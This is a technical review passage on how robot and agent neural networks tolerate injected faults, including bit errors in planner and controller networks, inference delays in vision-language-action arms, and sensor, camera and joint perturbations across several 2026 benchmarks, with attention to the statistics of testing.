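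Bit flips in the control module did the most damage in these tests, and flips in perception did the least. This agrees with DriveFI, where the throttle command and the controller's input together accounted for 42 percent of the critical faults. It is also compatible with the five times higher odds of a collision after a missed vehicle, because a flipped bit in the perception software rarely makes a vehicle disappear for long. When a vehicle does disappear, for whatever reason, the controller plans as though the road were clear.

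### Bit errors in a planner and a controller

Many robots and game-playing agents use two neural networks. A large language model, the planner, breaks a task into subtasks, and a smaller network, the controller, chooses each movement. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how many bit errors each network can tolerate. The goal was to save battery power by running the chips at a lower voltage, but a lower voltage makes some circuits too slow to finish a calculation in time, which produces wrong bits.

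Their main test system was JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner has about 7.9 billion parameters and its controller has 61 million. The researchers converted the inputs of both networks' matrix multiplications to 8-bit numbers and randomly flipped bits in the results. The bit error rate is the probability that any given bit flips. They left the stored weights intact because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory. They ran each test condition at least 100 times.

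The planner's success rate collapsed near a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one wrong bit in 50 million. The controller kept working until the rate reached about 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, which is 5,000 times as high. A planner call takes about 50 times as much arithmetic as a controller call and so is exposed to more errors, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

Part of the explanation is that the agent calls the planner rarely but the controller at every step. One nonsensical instruction from the planner can send the agent in the wrong direction for hundreds of steps, while a bad decision by the controller can be corrected at the next step. Several different movements are also often acceptable.

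The planner and controller also differ in the values passed between their layers. In large language models such as the planner, a few of these values are far larger than the rest, and they dominate the statistics, such as the mean, that a step called normalisation uses to rescale all the values in a layer. In one planner example, a single error moved the mean from 5.36 to 9.93 and distorted the whole layer's output. In the controller, where the values are more even, an error changed the corresponding measure of spread only from 7.05 to 7.21.

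Xie and colleagues support this explanation by spreading the large values across many numbers. This change does not alter the planner's output when there are no errors, but it raises the success rate when there are. A simpler safeguard, which sets any implausibly large result to zero, raised success at making a wooden pickaxe from 0 to 85 percent at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵.

Timing mattered for the controller too. Bit errors only changed the agent's route while it was searching for trees, but the same errors could make it fail once it had started chopping, which takes a sequence of precise blows. An average over the whole task mixes the two phases, and a tester who injected errors mostly during the search would overestimate the controller's tolerance.

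### What random trials can miss

If a randomly drawn fault is critical with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all miss with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one fault in 100,000 is critical, 5,000 random trials have a 95 percent chance of finding no failures. A team would need about 300,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At nine minutes per simulation, as in the DriveFI estimate, those trials would take one machine about five years.

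When none of $n$ trials fails, the formula also gives a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate of roughly $3/n$, which is 0.06 percent for 5,000 trials. If a million cars each met one such fault a year, that test result would be compatible with up to 600 hazards a year.

Even this limit applies only to the average harm from faults that occur in the same proportions as in the test, not to the harm from the worst fault. A policy that fails in 0.01 percent of random trials may fail every time under one particular fault. Combinations make the problem worse, since the 98,400 single faults in one of DriveFI's scenarios form about 4.8 billion pairs. In simulations from *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three selected weight errors kept a robot policy from succeeding in any of 50 runs. With 300 random errors, it still succeeded in 80 percent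 of runs, close to its 88 percent without errors.

For some faults, though, an engineer does need the average. Radiation flips bits regardless of what is happening on the road, so random sampling is a reasonable way to estimate the harm from those flips, and the calculations under ISO 26262 rest on similar reasoning. Other faults depend on the driving situation. A processor is more likely to fall behind when the camera shows a crowded junction, which is also where the car has the least room for error. A test that spreads such delays evenly over the whole drive will underestimate how often they cause a crash.

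Guided search has the opposite weakness, because its hit rate, such as DriveFI's 82 percent, does not measure the probability that a car will crash after a fault. A search that finds nothing may also have relied on a poor model. A useful test report would therefore give the failure rate under random faults, with its upper limit, and separately the worst fault found by search, along with how many candidates the search considered and how many it simulated.

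## Delayed inference in robot manipulation

A robot arm controlled by a large neural network has a delay even when nothing is broken. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) uses a figure of about 150 milliseconds for one call to π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. A slow network connection or a second program competing for the same processor adds to this. Injecting a delay therefore lengthens the one that every such robot already has, by an amount testers can set exactly.

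VLALagBench measures how much the delay hurts performance when the target is moving. The drop from 71.5 to 40.5 percent on the task with the bowl and the moving plate was measured with one policy (π0.5), one speed and one way of handling the delay, and all three affected the result.

### Action chunks and execution modes

A VLA typically predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one inference call. The robot executes only part of the chunk before switching to a newer one, and the number of actions it executes is the execution horizon, H. In VLALagBench the arm executes 20 actions a second, so each action takes one control step of 50 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues measure the inference latency, L, in these steps, so a delay of 100 milliseconds is L = 2. They set H to 5, although the models predict 10 or 16 actions per call.

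In synchronous execution, the simplest arrangement, the robot stands still for L steps and then executes H actions. Lazy asynchronous execution removes the pause by requesting the next chunk when L actions remain, so the new chunk arrives just as the old actions run out. By then the image used for the new chunk is L steps old, so the robot skips the chunk's first L actions and executes the next H. In continuous asynchronous execution, the robot sends a new request as soon as the previous chunk arrives. It again skips L actions, but executes only L more before the next chunk replaces the rest.

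The modes also differ in observation staleness, the average time between taking an image and executing an action based on it. In synchronous execution, the first action starts L steps after the image and the last one H − 1 steps after that, so the average is (H − 1)/2 + L. Lazy execution has the same average, because skipping L actions takes the robot to the point it would otherwise have reached by waiting. In continuous execution, the robot uses the actions planned for L to 2L − 1 steps after the image, so the average is (3L − 1)/2.

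For H = 5 and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the three modes compare as follows:

| Mode | Pause per chunk | Average staleness | Time between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 100 ms | 200 ms | 350 ms |
| Lazy asynchronous | none | 200 ms | 250 ms |
| Continuous asynchronous | none | 125 ms | 100 ms |

Continuous execution works with fresher images, but the model has to answer ten requests a second instead of about three.

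With a delay of 50 milliseconds, continuous execution has an average staleness of 50 milliseconds. Synchronous execution averages 100 milliseconds even when inference is instant, because the arm still carries out five actions based on one image. The "zero latency" baseline therefore depends on H, and a system with some delay can do better. At a delay of 250 milliseconds, the advantage is gone and the two asynchronous modes run the same schedule.

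### Results on moving targets

Wen and colleagues tested three public models, π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, on four simulated tasks. The arm drops a package into a moving basket (release), puts a bowl on a moving plate (set-down), picks a bowl off a moving cabinet (grasping) or pulls open a drawer in a moving cabinet. The targets travel along closed paths at constant speeds between 0.001 and 0.2 metres per second. The delays range from 0 to 250 milliseconds, and each success rate comes from 200 runs.

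When the target barely moved, a 200-millisecond inference delay changed π0.5's success rate in synchronous execution by a few percentage points. When the target moved at 0.1 metres per second, a 100-millisecond delay lowered the success rate by 31 points for set-down but only 12.5 points for grasping. Even the smaller drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points if the two sets of runs are independent.

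Part of the difference comes from how precisely the arm has to work. The bowl counts as set down only if its centre is within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. If the arm acts on information 200 milliseconds older, a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second has travelled another 2 centimetres, which uses up two-thirds of that tolerance. The basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide, so the same error matters much less when the arm releases an object into it.

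Pauses cause a different problem by slowing the arm. The policies learned from demonstrations with motionless objects, and π0.5 moves its hand at almost the same speed however fast the target is moving. Pauses of 200 milliseconds lower its average approach speed during release by 34 percent, and the arm falls behind the basket. Pauses also make it harder to open the drawer, because the gripper has to keep up with the cabinet while pulling.

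Lazy execution helps separate the two causes because it removes the pauses without changing the average staleness. On the release task, at 0.1 metres per second with a 200-millisecond delay, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised the success rate of π0.5 from 48.5 to 81.5 percent and that of MolmoAct2 from 57.0 to 92.0 percent. Most of the loss on this task therefore came from the pauses. On the set-down task, at 0.125 metres per second, π0.5 succeeded in 51.5 percent of runs with synchronous execution and no delay, and in 70.0 percent with continuous execution and a 50-millisecond delay. Here the improvement came from fresher images.

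The separation isn't perfect, because asynchronous execution also makes the robot use later parts of each chunk. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, the robot executes only the sixth to tenth actions of every chunk after the first. When the basket was almost motionless, this lowered success at release from 93.0 to 76.0 percent, while synchronous execution still reached 91.0 percent. Since the basket hardly moved and the arm never paused, the most likely explanation is that the model predicts later actions less accurately.

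Wen and colleagues also checked where in each task the runs failed. Averaged over all speeds, 200 milliseconds of synchronous delay lowered the share of grasping runs in which π0.5 picked up the moving bowl from 85 to 73 percent. Once it held the bowl, the arm placed it on the stationary plate 91 percent of the time with the delay and 94 percent without it. This difference between the two stages is good evidence that the injected delay caused the failures.

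### Converting delay into speed

A delay makes these tasks harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues turned this observation into a formula that predicts success under delay from measurements without it:

$$S(v) \approx S_0(\lambda v), \qquad \lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{s - s_0}{s_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}$$

$S_0(v)$ is the success rate at target speed $v$ without delay, and $S(v)$ is the rate with delay. Staleness is $s_0$ without the delay and $s$ with it, and $I$ is the number of steps the robot spends waiting per chunk. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure how sensitive a policy is to staleness and pauses, respectively, on a particular task. The researchers fit them to a sample of test results.

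For π0.5 on set-down, $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.32. With H = 5 and synchronous execution, staleness is 2 steps without delay and 4 steps at 100 milliseconds, and the robot waits 2 steps per chunk. The speed factor is then

$$\lambda = 1 + 0.33 \cdot \frac{4-2}{2} + 0.32 \cdot \frac{2}{5} \approx 1.46$$

A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second is about as hard to hit with this delay as one moving at 0.146 metres per second without it. The factor λ can also fall below one. For continuous execution at 50 milliseconds, staleness is 1 step and the robot never waits, so λ is 0.835. A plate moving at 0.125 metres per second should then be as hard to hit as one moving at 0.104 metres per second without delay. Interpolating between the success rates measured without delay gives about 68 percent, close to the 70.0 percent that Wen and colleagues observed.

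The same calculation with their coefficients for π0.5 gives the following speed factors at 200 milliseconds:

| Task | a (staleness) | b (pauses) | λ, synchronous | λ, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 0.94 |

Synchronous execution effectively doubles the drawer's speed. Lazy execution removes this penalty entirely but barely improves grasping.

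To test the formula, Wen and colleagues fitted it to runs at 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds and predicted success rates at 50, 150 and 250. The root-mean-square error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Chance variation in 200-run samples would produce an error of about 4 points even if the formula were exactly right, so it predicts π0.5's success well for a formula with only two coefficients per task. The error grew with the delay, from 4.2 points at 50 milliseconds to 7.0 at 250.

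The formula does not work for GR00T N1.7. Its fitted $a$ on set-down is −1.00, which would mean that older images make the task easier. The model is very sensitive to where the target starts. It succeeded in roughly 97 percent of runs with the benchmark's original layouts, but in 56 percent of set-down runs when the plate started elsewhere on its path and barely moved. Even without delay, it did better with the fastest plates than with nearly motionless ones. If success doesn't fall as the target speeds up, a delay cannot sensibly be expressed as extra speed.

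MolmoAct2 has a milder version of this problem because it often leaves the bowl on the rim of the plate and stops. When the plate is nearly motionless, 74 percent of runs succeed. When the plate moves at 0.025 metres per second, its motion drags the bowl onto it, and all 200 runs succeed.

### A check on a physical arm

Wen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with MolmoAct2 on a small physical arm, the SO-101. A motor pulled a bag, a case, a bowl or a plate along a straight 30-centimetre path. The model needed a median of 209 milliseconds per call on this setup, so they could not test a fast response. They held back each chunk of actions until 267, 367 or 467 milliseconds after the image it was based on.

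All runs with motionless targets succeeded. When a small bag moved at 0.02 metres per second, the arm picked it up and placed it in three of five runs with a 267-millisecond delay and in none of five with a 467-millisecond delay. When the arm had to drop the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second with a 267-millisecond delay, synchronous execution succeeded in two of five runs, lazy execution in four and continuous execution in all five.

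These results agree with the simulations but are weak evidence on their own. If the longer delay had no effect, all three successes with the small bag would still fall into the same group of five about one time in six. The split between two and five successes would be just as likely. The motionless runs are more useful because they show that the arm, the objects and the policy worked at every delay tested.

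### Two seconds without harm, 60 milliseconds with it

In *vla.cpp*, a paper about software for running VLAs on different processors, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer delay and found no measurable drop in success. They ran GR00T N1.7 on ALOHA, a physical robot, and held back each finished chunk by up to 2,000 milliseconds. The robot succeeded in nine or ten of ten runs at every delay. The scenes were almost motionless, and the robot waited during the delays. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop.

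Success rates can also hide the effect of a delay when most failures have another cause. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had an industrial arm pick up a cup and drop it into a basket, running the model on each of four computers. The time between request and answer ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds. The arm succeeded in 15 of 20 runs with the fastest computer and 14 of 20 with the slowest. It grasped the cup and carried it to the basket in all 80 runs, and all 27 failures happened when it let go, so the success rate was a poor measure of the delay's effect.

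The arm spent 8 percent of its time waiting for the fastest computer and 73 percent waiting for the slowest, and its average pace fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions a second. It needed a similar number of actions to reach the cup in both cases, so the task took about 19 seconds with the fastest computer and 70 with the slowest, a difference that would matter in a factory. The four computers also differed in network connection and, in one case, numerical precision, so this experiment isolates the effect of delay less cleanly than the one that injected delays on ALOHA.

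At the other extreme, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, report that artificially raising inference latency to 60 milliseconds made a robot arm noticeably shaky and substantially reduced its performance. They give no success rates for this test. They had trained the policy in simulation to insert pegs, screw in table legs and assemble drawers, then transferred it to the physical arm. Camera, processing and inference together normally took about 40 milliseconds, and the arm moved smoothly. Inference alone normally took 5 milliseconds, so if they raised only that part, the total delay was closer to 95 milliseconds than to 60.

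Target speed can't explain the trouble in these tasks, because no target was moving away from the arm. The policy is a small network that chooses one movement at a time, ten times a second, and the arm keeps moving while the network computes. The policy probably corrects the arm's position using an outdated image of the arm, overshoots, and then corrects again. ALOHA stood still during its two-second waits, so its next image always showed accurately where its arm was. A latency test with motionless objects can therefore reveal problems if the robot moves during the delay and the task requires fine contact.

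### Keeping the arm moving

*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy designed specifically to handle objects in motion. It has 0.4 billion parameters, which is small for a VLA, and uses continuous execution, with no pauses between chunks. The policy measures how long each inference call took and skips the actions in the chunk that were due during that time. In simulations with objects rolling at up to one metre per second, it succeeded in 47.1 percent of 1,800 runs. Success fell to 39.7 percent without skipping, 36.1 percent with skipping but with pauses between chunks, and 30.3 percent with pauses and no skipping.

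The researchers then injected extra delay. DynamicVLA predicts actions in chunks of 20, and the arm executes 25 actions a second, one per step. Each inference call takes about 6 steps, so when a chunk arrives, its first 6 actions are out of date. The remaining 14 are more than enough for the next 6-step wait. With 4 extra steps of delay, 10 actions remain for a 10-step wait, barely enough to keep the arm moving. With 6 extra steps, 8 actions remain for a 12-step wait, so the arm has to stop.

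| Extra delay | Arm has to pause | Success |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 47.06% |
| 80 ms | no | 47.06% |
| 160 ms | no | 47.06% |
| 240 ms | yes | 44.44% |
| 320 ms | yes | 41.94% |

The success rate begins to drop exactly where the arithmetic predicts, but the identical rates in the top three rows are harder to explain. An extra 160 milliseconds makes the images older, and VLALagBench found that this alone can hurt, so I would expect some loss before the arm starts to pause. Chance would also typically move the success rate by a point or two between sets of 1,800 runs, yet neither the success rate nor the average completion time changes across the three rows. I would want to see this test repeated before concluding that DynamicVLA tolerates an extra 160 milliseconds without loss.

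Wen and colleagues tested the same policy in VLALagBench and, based on their fit, attributed most of its losses in grasping to pauses. π0.5 had lost most of its grasping success to stale images. The two policies grasped different objects in different simulators, but the contrast suggests that sensitivity to delay depends on the policy as well as the task.

Asynchronous execution can jolt the robot when it switches between chunks that disagree, for example when the old chunk steers the hand left around an obstacle and the new one steers it right. Real-time chunking addresses this by treating the actions that the robot will execute during inference as fixed and generating the rest of the new chunk to fit them, much as an image program fills in a missing part of a photograph. Chen found that guiding the generation this way multiplied the inference time by about 1.8 in his implementation, so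 a call of 150 milliseconds would take 270.

Real-time chunking has so far helped very little with moving objects. With the skipping of outdated actions switched off, Xie and colleagues compared ways of joining chunks in DynamicVLA. Real-time chunking, for which they trained a separate version of the policy, succeeded in 39.8 percent of runs, against 39.7 percent for switching straight to the newest chunk. It also made the motion about 6 percent less jerky. The small gain in success makes sense, because a smoother transition adds no information about where the object has gone. However, Xie and colleagues had developed a competing method, and the original study of real-time chunking also included injected delays and dynamic tasks, according to Nguyen and colleagues. This single benchmark therefore can't settle how well real-time chunking works elsewhere.

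Remedies for delay can also interfere with each other. Chen took a method that speeds up a robot's movements and ran it asynchronously, and successes fell from 45 to 20 out of 50. The software did not correctly track how much of each plan the arm had already carried out, so the arm repeated or skipped parts of the movement. A version that correctly added up the planned movements succeeded 47 times. A delay test that used only synchronous execution would have missed this bug.

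### What a standard delay has to specify

A result such as "80 percent success at a delay of 100 milliseconds" means little without the speed of the target. Testers should report success at several target speeds, including zero, or at least the speed at which success falls to 50 percent. In VLALagBench's tests of DynamicVLA with synchronous execution, a delay of 240 milliseconds lowered this 50 percent speed from 0.21 to 0.13 metres per second for release and from 0.080 to 0.047 metres per second for grasping. These figures are easy to compare with the speed of a real conveyor belt.

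The execution mode is harder to standardise. A benchmark that prescribes synchronous execution doesn't measure the main strength of a policy designed to run asynchronously. If developers choose the mode freely, they may pick continuous execution and assume a processor that can handle 20 requests a second. A fair condition would fix the delay and the maximum request rate, let developers choose the mode, and require a synchronous result for comparison. Developers should also report the execution horizon, which is the number of predicted actions the arm executes before taking a new observation. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues with motionless objects, a policy that predicts 50 actions per call succeeded in 98 percent of runs with a horizon of 16 and in 38 percent with a horizon of 50.

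A success rate measured this way describes a whole system. Wen and colleagues simulated π0.5 on set-down at 0.075 metres per second with the delays of several real setups, using the best mode for each. With the same weights, it succeeded in 95.0 percent of runs with the delay of a nearby server reached over WiFi and in 41.5 percent with the delay of a slow cloud server.

Task deadlines can bias the result in either direction. VLALagBench gives the arm 600 actions, which take 30 seconds without delay, and doesn't count the time spent waiting. With a 250-millisecond delay in synchronous execution, the same 600 actions take 60 seconds, and the target keeps circling during the waits. Excluding waiting time is sensible for testing whether delay makes the movements worse, because runs don't fail merely for lack of time. On the physical arm, however, the run ended when the object left the camera's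 view, after 15 seconds at the lower speed and 6 at the higher one. A standard test should state which kind of deadline it uses, and preferably report results under both.

Chen's measure counts successes per 1,000 control steps, including steps spent waiting, so both delays and failures lower the score. It would have shown the difference between the four computers that ran the cup task. A robot that works fast but fails often can still score well, so the measure is best reported alongside the success rate.

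### Delays that vary and answers that get lost

The delays injected in these five papers are constant within each run, and none of the papers drops messages between the robot and the model. Wen and colleagues removed most of the natural variation in delay on their physical arm by holding back every chunk until the set time. DynamicVLA copes with natural variation because it measures how long each call takes, but the extra delay in its test was fixed.

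Constant delays are a reasonable place to start because they make cause and effect easy to see. On real networks and shared computers, delays vary, and the average can be misleading. Suppose a robot uses continuous execution with 10 actions per chunk at 20 actions a second, and 95 percent of calls take 100 milliseconds while the other 5 percent take 600. The average is 125 milliseconds, and if every call took that long, the robot would never run out of actions. With the varying delay, a chunk that arrives after 100 milliseconds has 400 milliseconds of actions left, so the arm stops for 200 milliseconds whenever the next call is slow. That would happen about every two and a half seconds, possibly while the gripper is closing.

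Varying the delay also tests whether the robot's software accounts for the age of each chunk. If the software always skips two actions and an answer arrives after five steps, the arm starts with an action meant for three steps earlier. DynamicVLA lost about 7 percentage points when it stopped skipping outdated actions, which gives an idea of how much such a mistake can hurt performance.

Unlike a constant delay, a lost message forces the robot to decide how long to wait before asking again, and whether to hold still or finish the old chunk in the meantime. If it asks again and both answers arrive, it has to recognise and discard the older one. A tester can inject delays and losses between the robot and the model with a network emulator such as NetEm, without changing the policy. The fault profile would list the distribution of delays, the share of lost messages and whether losses come singly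 or in bursts. Bursts matter because one that outlasts the chunk leaves the arm with nothing to execute, while the same number of losses spread over a minute might do no harm.

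## Faults at each stage of the robot's control loop

Even when its model answers on time, a robot can have a smeared lens or a stiff joint, or mishear an instruction. Three studies from 2026 inject such faults one at a time while testing policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. VLALagBench adapts its moving targets from the same tasks. The best open VLAs succeed in 93 to 98 percent of ordinary LIBERO runs.

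### Twenty-two perturbations

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 perturbations. Ten alter the camera image, for example with blur or a splash of coffee. Four alter the instruction, three alter the robot's readings of its joints and hand position (proprioception), three alter the commands to the arm, and two alter the objects on the table. Each perturbation has three strengths, and at each strength a policy attempts 40 tasks with five random seeds. Every perturbed run has a matching clean run, and the total including clean runs is 93,800.

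The policies succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of clean runs and in 40 to 63 percent of perturbed runs, averaged over all perturbations. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95 percent of clean runs and CogACT in 94 percent, a difference of two runs in 200, which is too small to rank them. Under perturbation, CogACT succeeded in 58 percent of runs and AVA-VLA in 50 percent.

The policies differ even more on individual perturbations than on the average. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2 percent of its clean success rate and TBD-VLA kept 69 percent. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5 to 0.5 percent, while five of the other policies kept at least 60 percent of their clean success rates. The overall score also depends on which tests the benchmark includes. Vision accounts for 10/22 of the score only because the benchmark has ten vision perturbations.

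Rankings of the stages also vary between studies. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 perturbations and concluded that policies were most fragile to action faults. In LIBERO-MOR, policies kept 61 percent of their fault-free success rate under action faults, compared with 54 to 56 percent under faults in vision, language or proprioception. But the action faults in *RobustVLA* included sudden spikes and random reversals, which LIBERO-MOR does not have, so a ranking of stages applies only to the faults tested.

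### A loss that even the mildest settings share

Even the mildest perturbations in LIBERO-MOR substantially lowered π0.5's success rate. The policy succeeded in 97 percent of clean runs, but in only 74.5 percent when the camera image was lightly JPEG-compressed, a change people would hardly notice. Across all 22 perturbations at the mildest strength, its success rate ranged from 60.5 to 76 percent. Making some perturbations stronger did no further harm. With brightness changes, for instance, the success rate was 74.0, 75.0 and 74.5 percent at the three strengths.

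So many unrelated changes lower success by about the same amount that something common to all the perturbed runs may be responsible. The time limit may be part of the cause, but as described it can't be all of it. Chen and colleagues stop every run after 220 steps, although a quarter of their tasks come from a suite with longer jobs, such as putting two pots on a stove. If nearly all of those ran out of time, success could not rise much above 75 percent. But the paper gives the same limit for the clean runs, and π0.5 reached 93 percent with five extra objects on the table.

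A run with the perturbation code active but its strength set to zero would help settle this. Iannillo and colleagues included such a control in their tests of agents. Without one, the differences between perturbation strengths in LIBERO-MOR are better evidence than the differences between its perturbed and clean runs.

### Late commands and an arm that waits

LIBERO-MOR's delay test delays every command to the arm by one, three or five steps, which is 50, 150 or 250 milliseconds at LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second. All seven policies got worse as the delay grew. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 72.5 percent of runs with the shortest delay, 63.5 percent with the middle one and 35.0 percent with the longest.

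Dropped commands harmed every policy less than the delay did. When the injector replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the commands with zero movement, π0.5 succeeded in 73.5, 76.5 and 72.5 percent of runs, respectively. When a command is dropped, the arm misses one movement, which the policy can make up after the next image, whereas the delay affects every command. The comparison holds only for these fault levels, since dropping nearly all commands would surely do more harm than a 50-millisecond delay.

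In VLALagBench, by contrast, a 200-millisecond delay changed π0.5's success by only a few percentage points when the target barely moved. The results may differ because the two benchmarks simulate different delays. In VLALagBench's synchronous mode, the arm holds its position and its last gripper command while it waits, so the scene still matches the image when the new actions arrive. In LIBERO-MOR, the arm keeps moving on earlier commands.

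Delayed commands can make a robot arm overshoot even when nothing in the scene moves. Suppose an image shows the bowl 8 centimetres ahead, and the policy orders eight 1-centimetre movements. If five earlier commands of the same size are still queued, the arm moves 13 centimetres and overshoots by 5. The next image shows the mistake, but the correction also arrives late.

The best support for this explanation is a pilot experiment in *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Commands that arrived 400 milliseconds late cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97 percent to 1 percent. According to the paper, the problem disappears without any change to the policy if the robot's software waits for the arm to settle and then requests a new plan, but the paper gives no success rate for this remedy.

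Movement during the delay can also be harmless if the policy expects it. *FlashVLA* (2026) describes a policy that starts computing its next chunk up to four steps early, while the arm finishes the current one, and keeps successive chunks consistent. It succeeded in 97.5 to 98.3 percent of LIBERO runs, compared with 96.9 percent for the synchronous baseline. Many ordinary simulations, such as the synchronous tests in *RAVEL* (2026), pause the simulated world until the actions arrive, so they don't penalize a slow model.

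| What happens during the delay | Result in largely static scenes |
|---|---|
| The simulated world stops (*RAVEL*) | no effect, by design |
| The arm holds still (VLALagBench, synchronous) | a few points at 200 ms for π0.5 |
| The arm moves and commands arrive late (LIBERO-MOR) | 72.5% success at 50 ms, 35.0% at 250 ms for π0.5 |
| The arm moves and commands arrive late (LIBERO-RIG pilot) | 1% success at 400 ms for OpenVLA-OFT |
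| The arm moves and the policy allows for it (*FlashVLA*) | at least 97.5% success at 1 to 4 steps |

The time limits differ too. VLALagBench allows 600 actions and doesn't count waiting, while LIBERO-MOR's 220-step limit includes the steps the arm spends overshooting and correcting itself. Some of LIBERO-MOR's failed runs might have succeeded with more time. The cause of the difference between acting on late commands and waiting is fairly clear, but its size is still unknown because none of these papers compares the two using the same policy, delay and time limit.

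Cui and colleagues left delay out of their benchmark's score because an engineer can remove it without changing the policy. That is reasonable for comparing policies, but a buyer of a whole robot still needs to know whether its software includes the fix. Waiting for the arm to settle also would not help with objects on a moving conveyor belt.

### Faults the camera cannot see

LIBERO-RIG changes only the robot's hardware and setup, and none of its faults produce an error message. It has 11 kinds of change, each at five levels, and nine VLAs attempted 500 runs per condition, or 881,500 in all. In this benchmark, a fault is observable if it would change at least one camera image while the arm and objects stay where they are, as bumping the camera would, and latent if every image would stay the same.

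A rotated action frame is a latent fault. The robot's forward direction no longer matches the camera's, so every commanded movement goes off at an angle. A 10-centimetre movement ends 1.7 centimetres from its target if the frame is rotated by 10 degrees, and 4.3 centimetres away if it is rotated by 25 degrees. The policy can detect the fault only by observing where the arm goes.

Success averaged over the eight policies that ran all four task suites fell from 93.2 percent in clean runs to 91.4 percent at the mildest level, 76.7 at the middle one and 50.9 at the harshest. The type of fault mattered a great deal:

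| Change | Type | Success, middle level | Success, harshest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace (20° and 50°) | observable | 44.8% | 30.6% |
| Scene camera twisted in place (10° and 25°) | observable | 59.6% | 30.7% |
| Robot base shifted (5 and 15 cm) and turned (10° and 25°) | observable | 69.2% | 33.1% |
| Action frame rotated (10° and 25°) | latent | 75.2% | 27.9% |
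| Noise in the reported hand position (1 and 5 cm) | latent | 93.1% | 89.7% |

The number of runs makes these averages look more precise than they are. If all runs at the middle level were independent, the 95 percent interval around 76.7 percent would be 0.4 points wide. But the runs share 40 tasks, and when Cui and colleagues account for this, the interval is 4.7 points wide. The same caution applies to LIBERO-MOR, which also has 40 tasks.

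Training on altered images did not protect policies against latent faults. OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on visual and other scene changes. It did much better than OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera moved (78.7 against 59.0 percent, averaged over the five levels), but no better when the action frame rotated (66.3 against 67.3 percent). Guo and colleagues found something similar with BYOVLA, which edits distracting regions out of the camera image. It raised success by an average of 4 points under visual faults but did not raise it under other faults.

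The form of the commands may matter more. X-VLA outputs the position the arm should reach, while the other policies output how far it should move from its current position. With a rotated action frame, X-VLA succeeded in 96.8 percent of runs, close to its 97.6 percent without the fault. A fixed goal lets the arm reduce the remaining error at every step. But X-VLA also differs in its training data and chunk length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of command form. X-VLA also did very badly when the scene camera moved.

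### Two opposite results for the same sensor

LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG give very different results for noise in the reported hand position. With 5 centimetres of noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 11.5 percent of runs in LIBERO-MOR and 94.7 percent in LIBERO-RIG. Both papers name the same public version of the policy. The difference in orientation noise (15 degrees in LIBERO-MOR, 8 in LIBERO-RIG) seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. In LIBERO-RIG, the policy kept its normal success rate on one task suite even when the reported pose was completely corrupted.

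Where the noise enters can make a large difference. LIBERO-RIG normally adds noise only to the position reported to the policy, while the controller that moves the arm still has the true position. When Cui and colleagues instead added 2 centimetres of noise to the controller's own estimate, success fell from 96 to 47 percent. A real sensor fault could affect both the policy's input and the controller, so LIBERO-RIG's main test understates the harm such a fault could do. LIBERO-MOR's paper also describes its noise as a change to the policy's inputs, so its disagreement with LIBERO-RIG remains unexplained.

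A policy may also be unaffected by a faulty sensor because it ignores that sensor. NORA and MolmoAct scored exactly the same with and without the noise because their software never passes the reported position to the network. Similarly, a policy that ignores its instructions would pass a test with garbled wording. Tests with another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, have found policies that do this.

### Checking that a task can still be done

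LIBERO-RIG shows more carefully than most benchmarks that its tasks remain solvable. For the rotated action frame, Cui and colleagues replay human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied to every command, and these replays succeed about as often as the originals. For changes in base position, table height and control rate, they use a scripted controller that follows the demonstrated path while reading the arm's true position.

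The scripted controller failed the check in 30 cases. In 29 of them, at least one VLA reached 30 percent or more of its clean success rate, and in the other, four policies succeeded 20 times in total. The researchers had planned to exclude cases that the controller couldn't solve, but kept them all after finding that this would have removed some of the tests that best separated good policies from bad ones.

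The check shows that success is possible under each condition, but not that it is possible in every run. In 5 percent of the runs with camera faults, an object needed for the task never appears properly in the altered scene camera, although the wrist camera may still show it. The replay is also given the rotation angle in advance, while the policy has to work it out from the arm's movements.

### When the body does not carry out the command

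Even a correct command can fail if a joint can't move. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one of the seven joints of a simulated arm, limited its range, or multiplied its friction by 150 to 300. They ran each policy 2,000 times under each condition.

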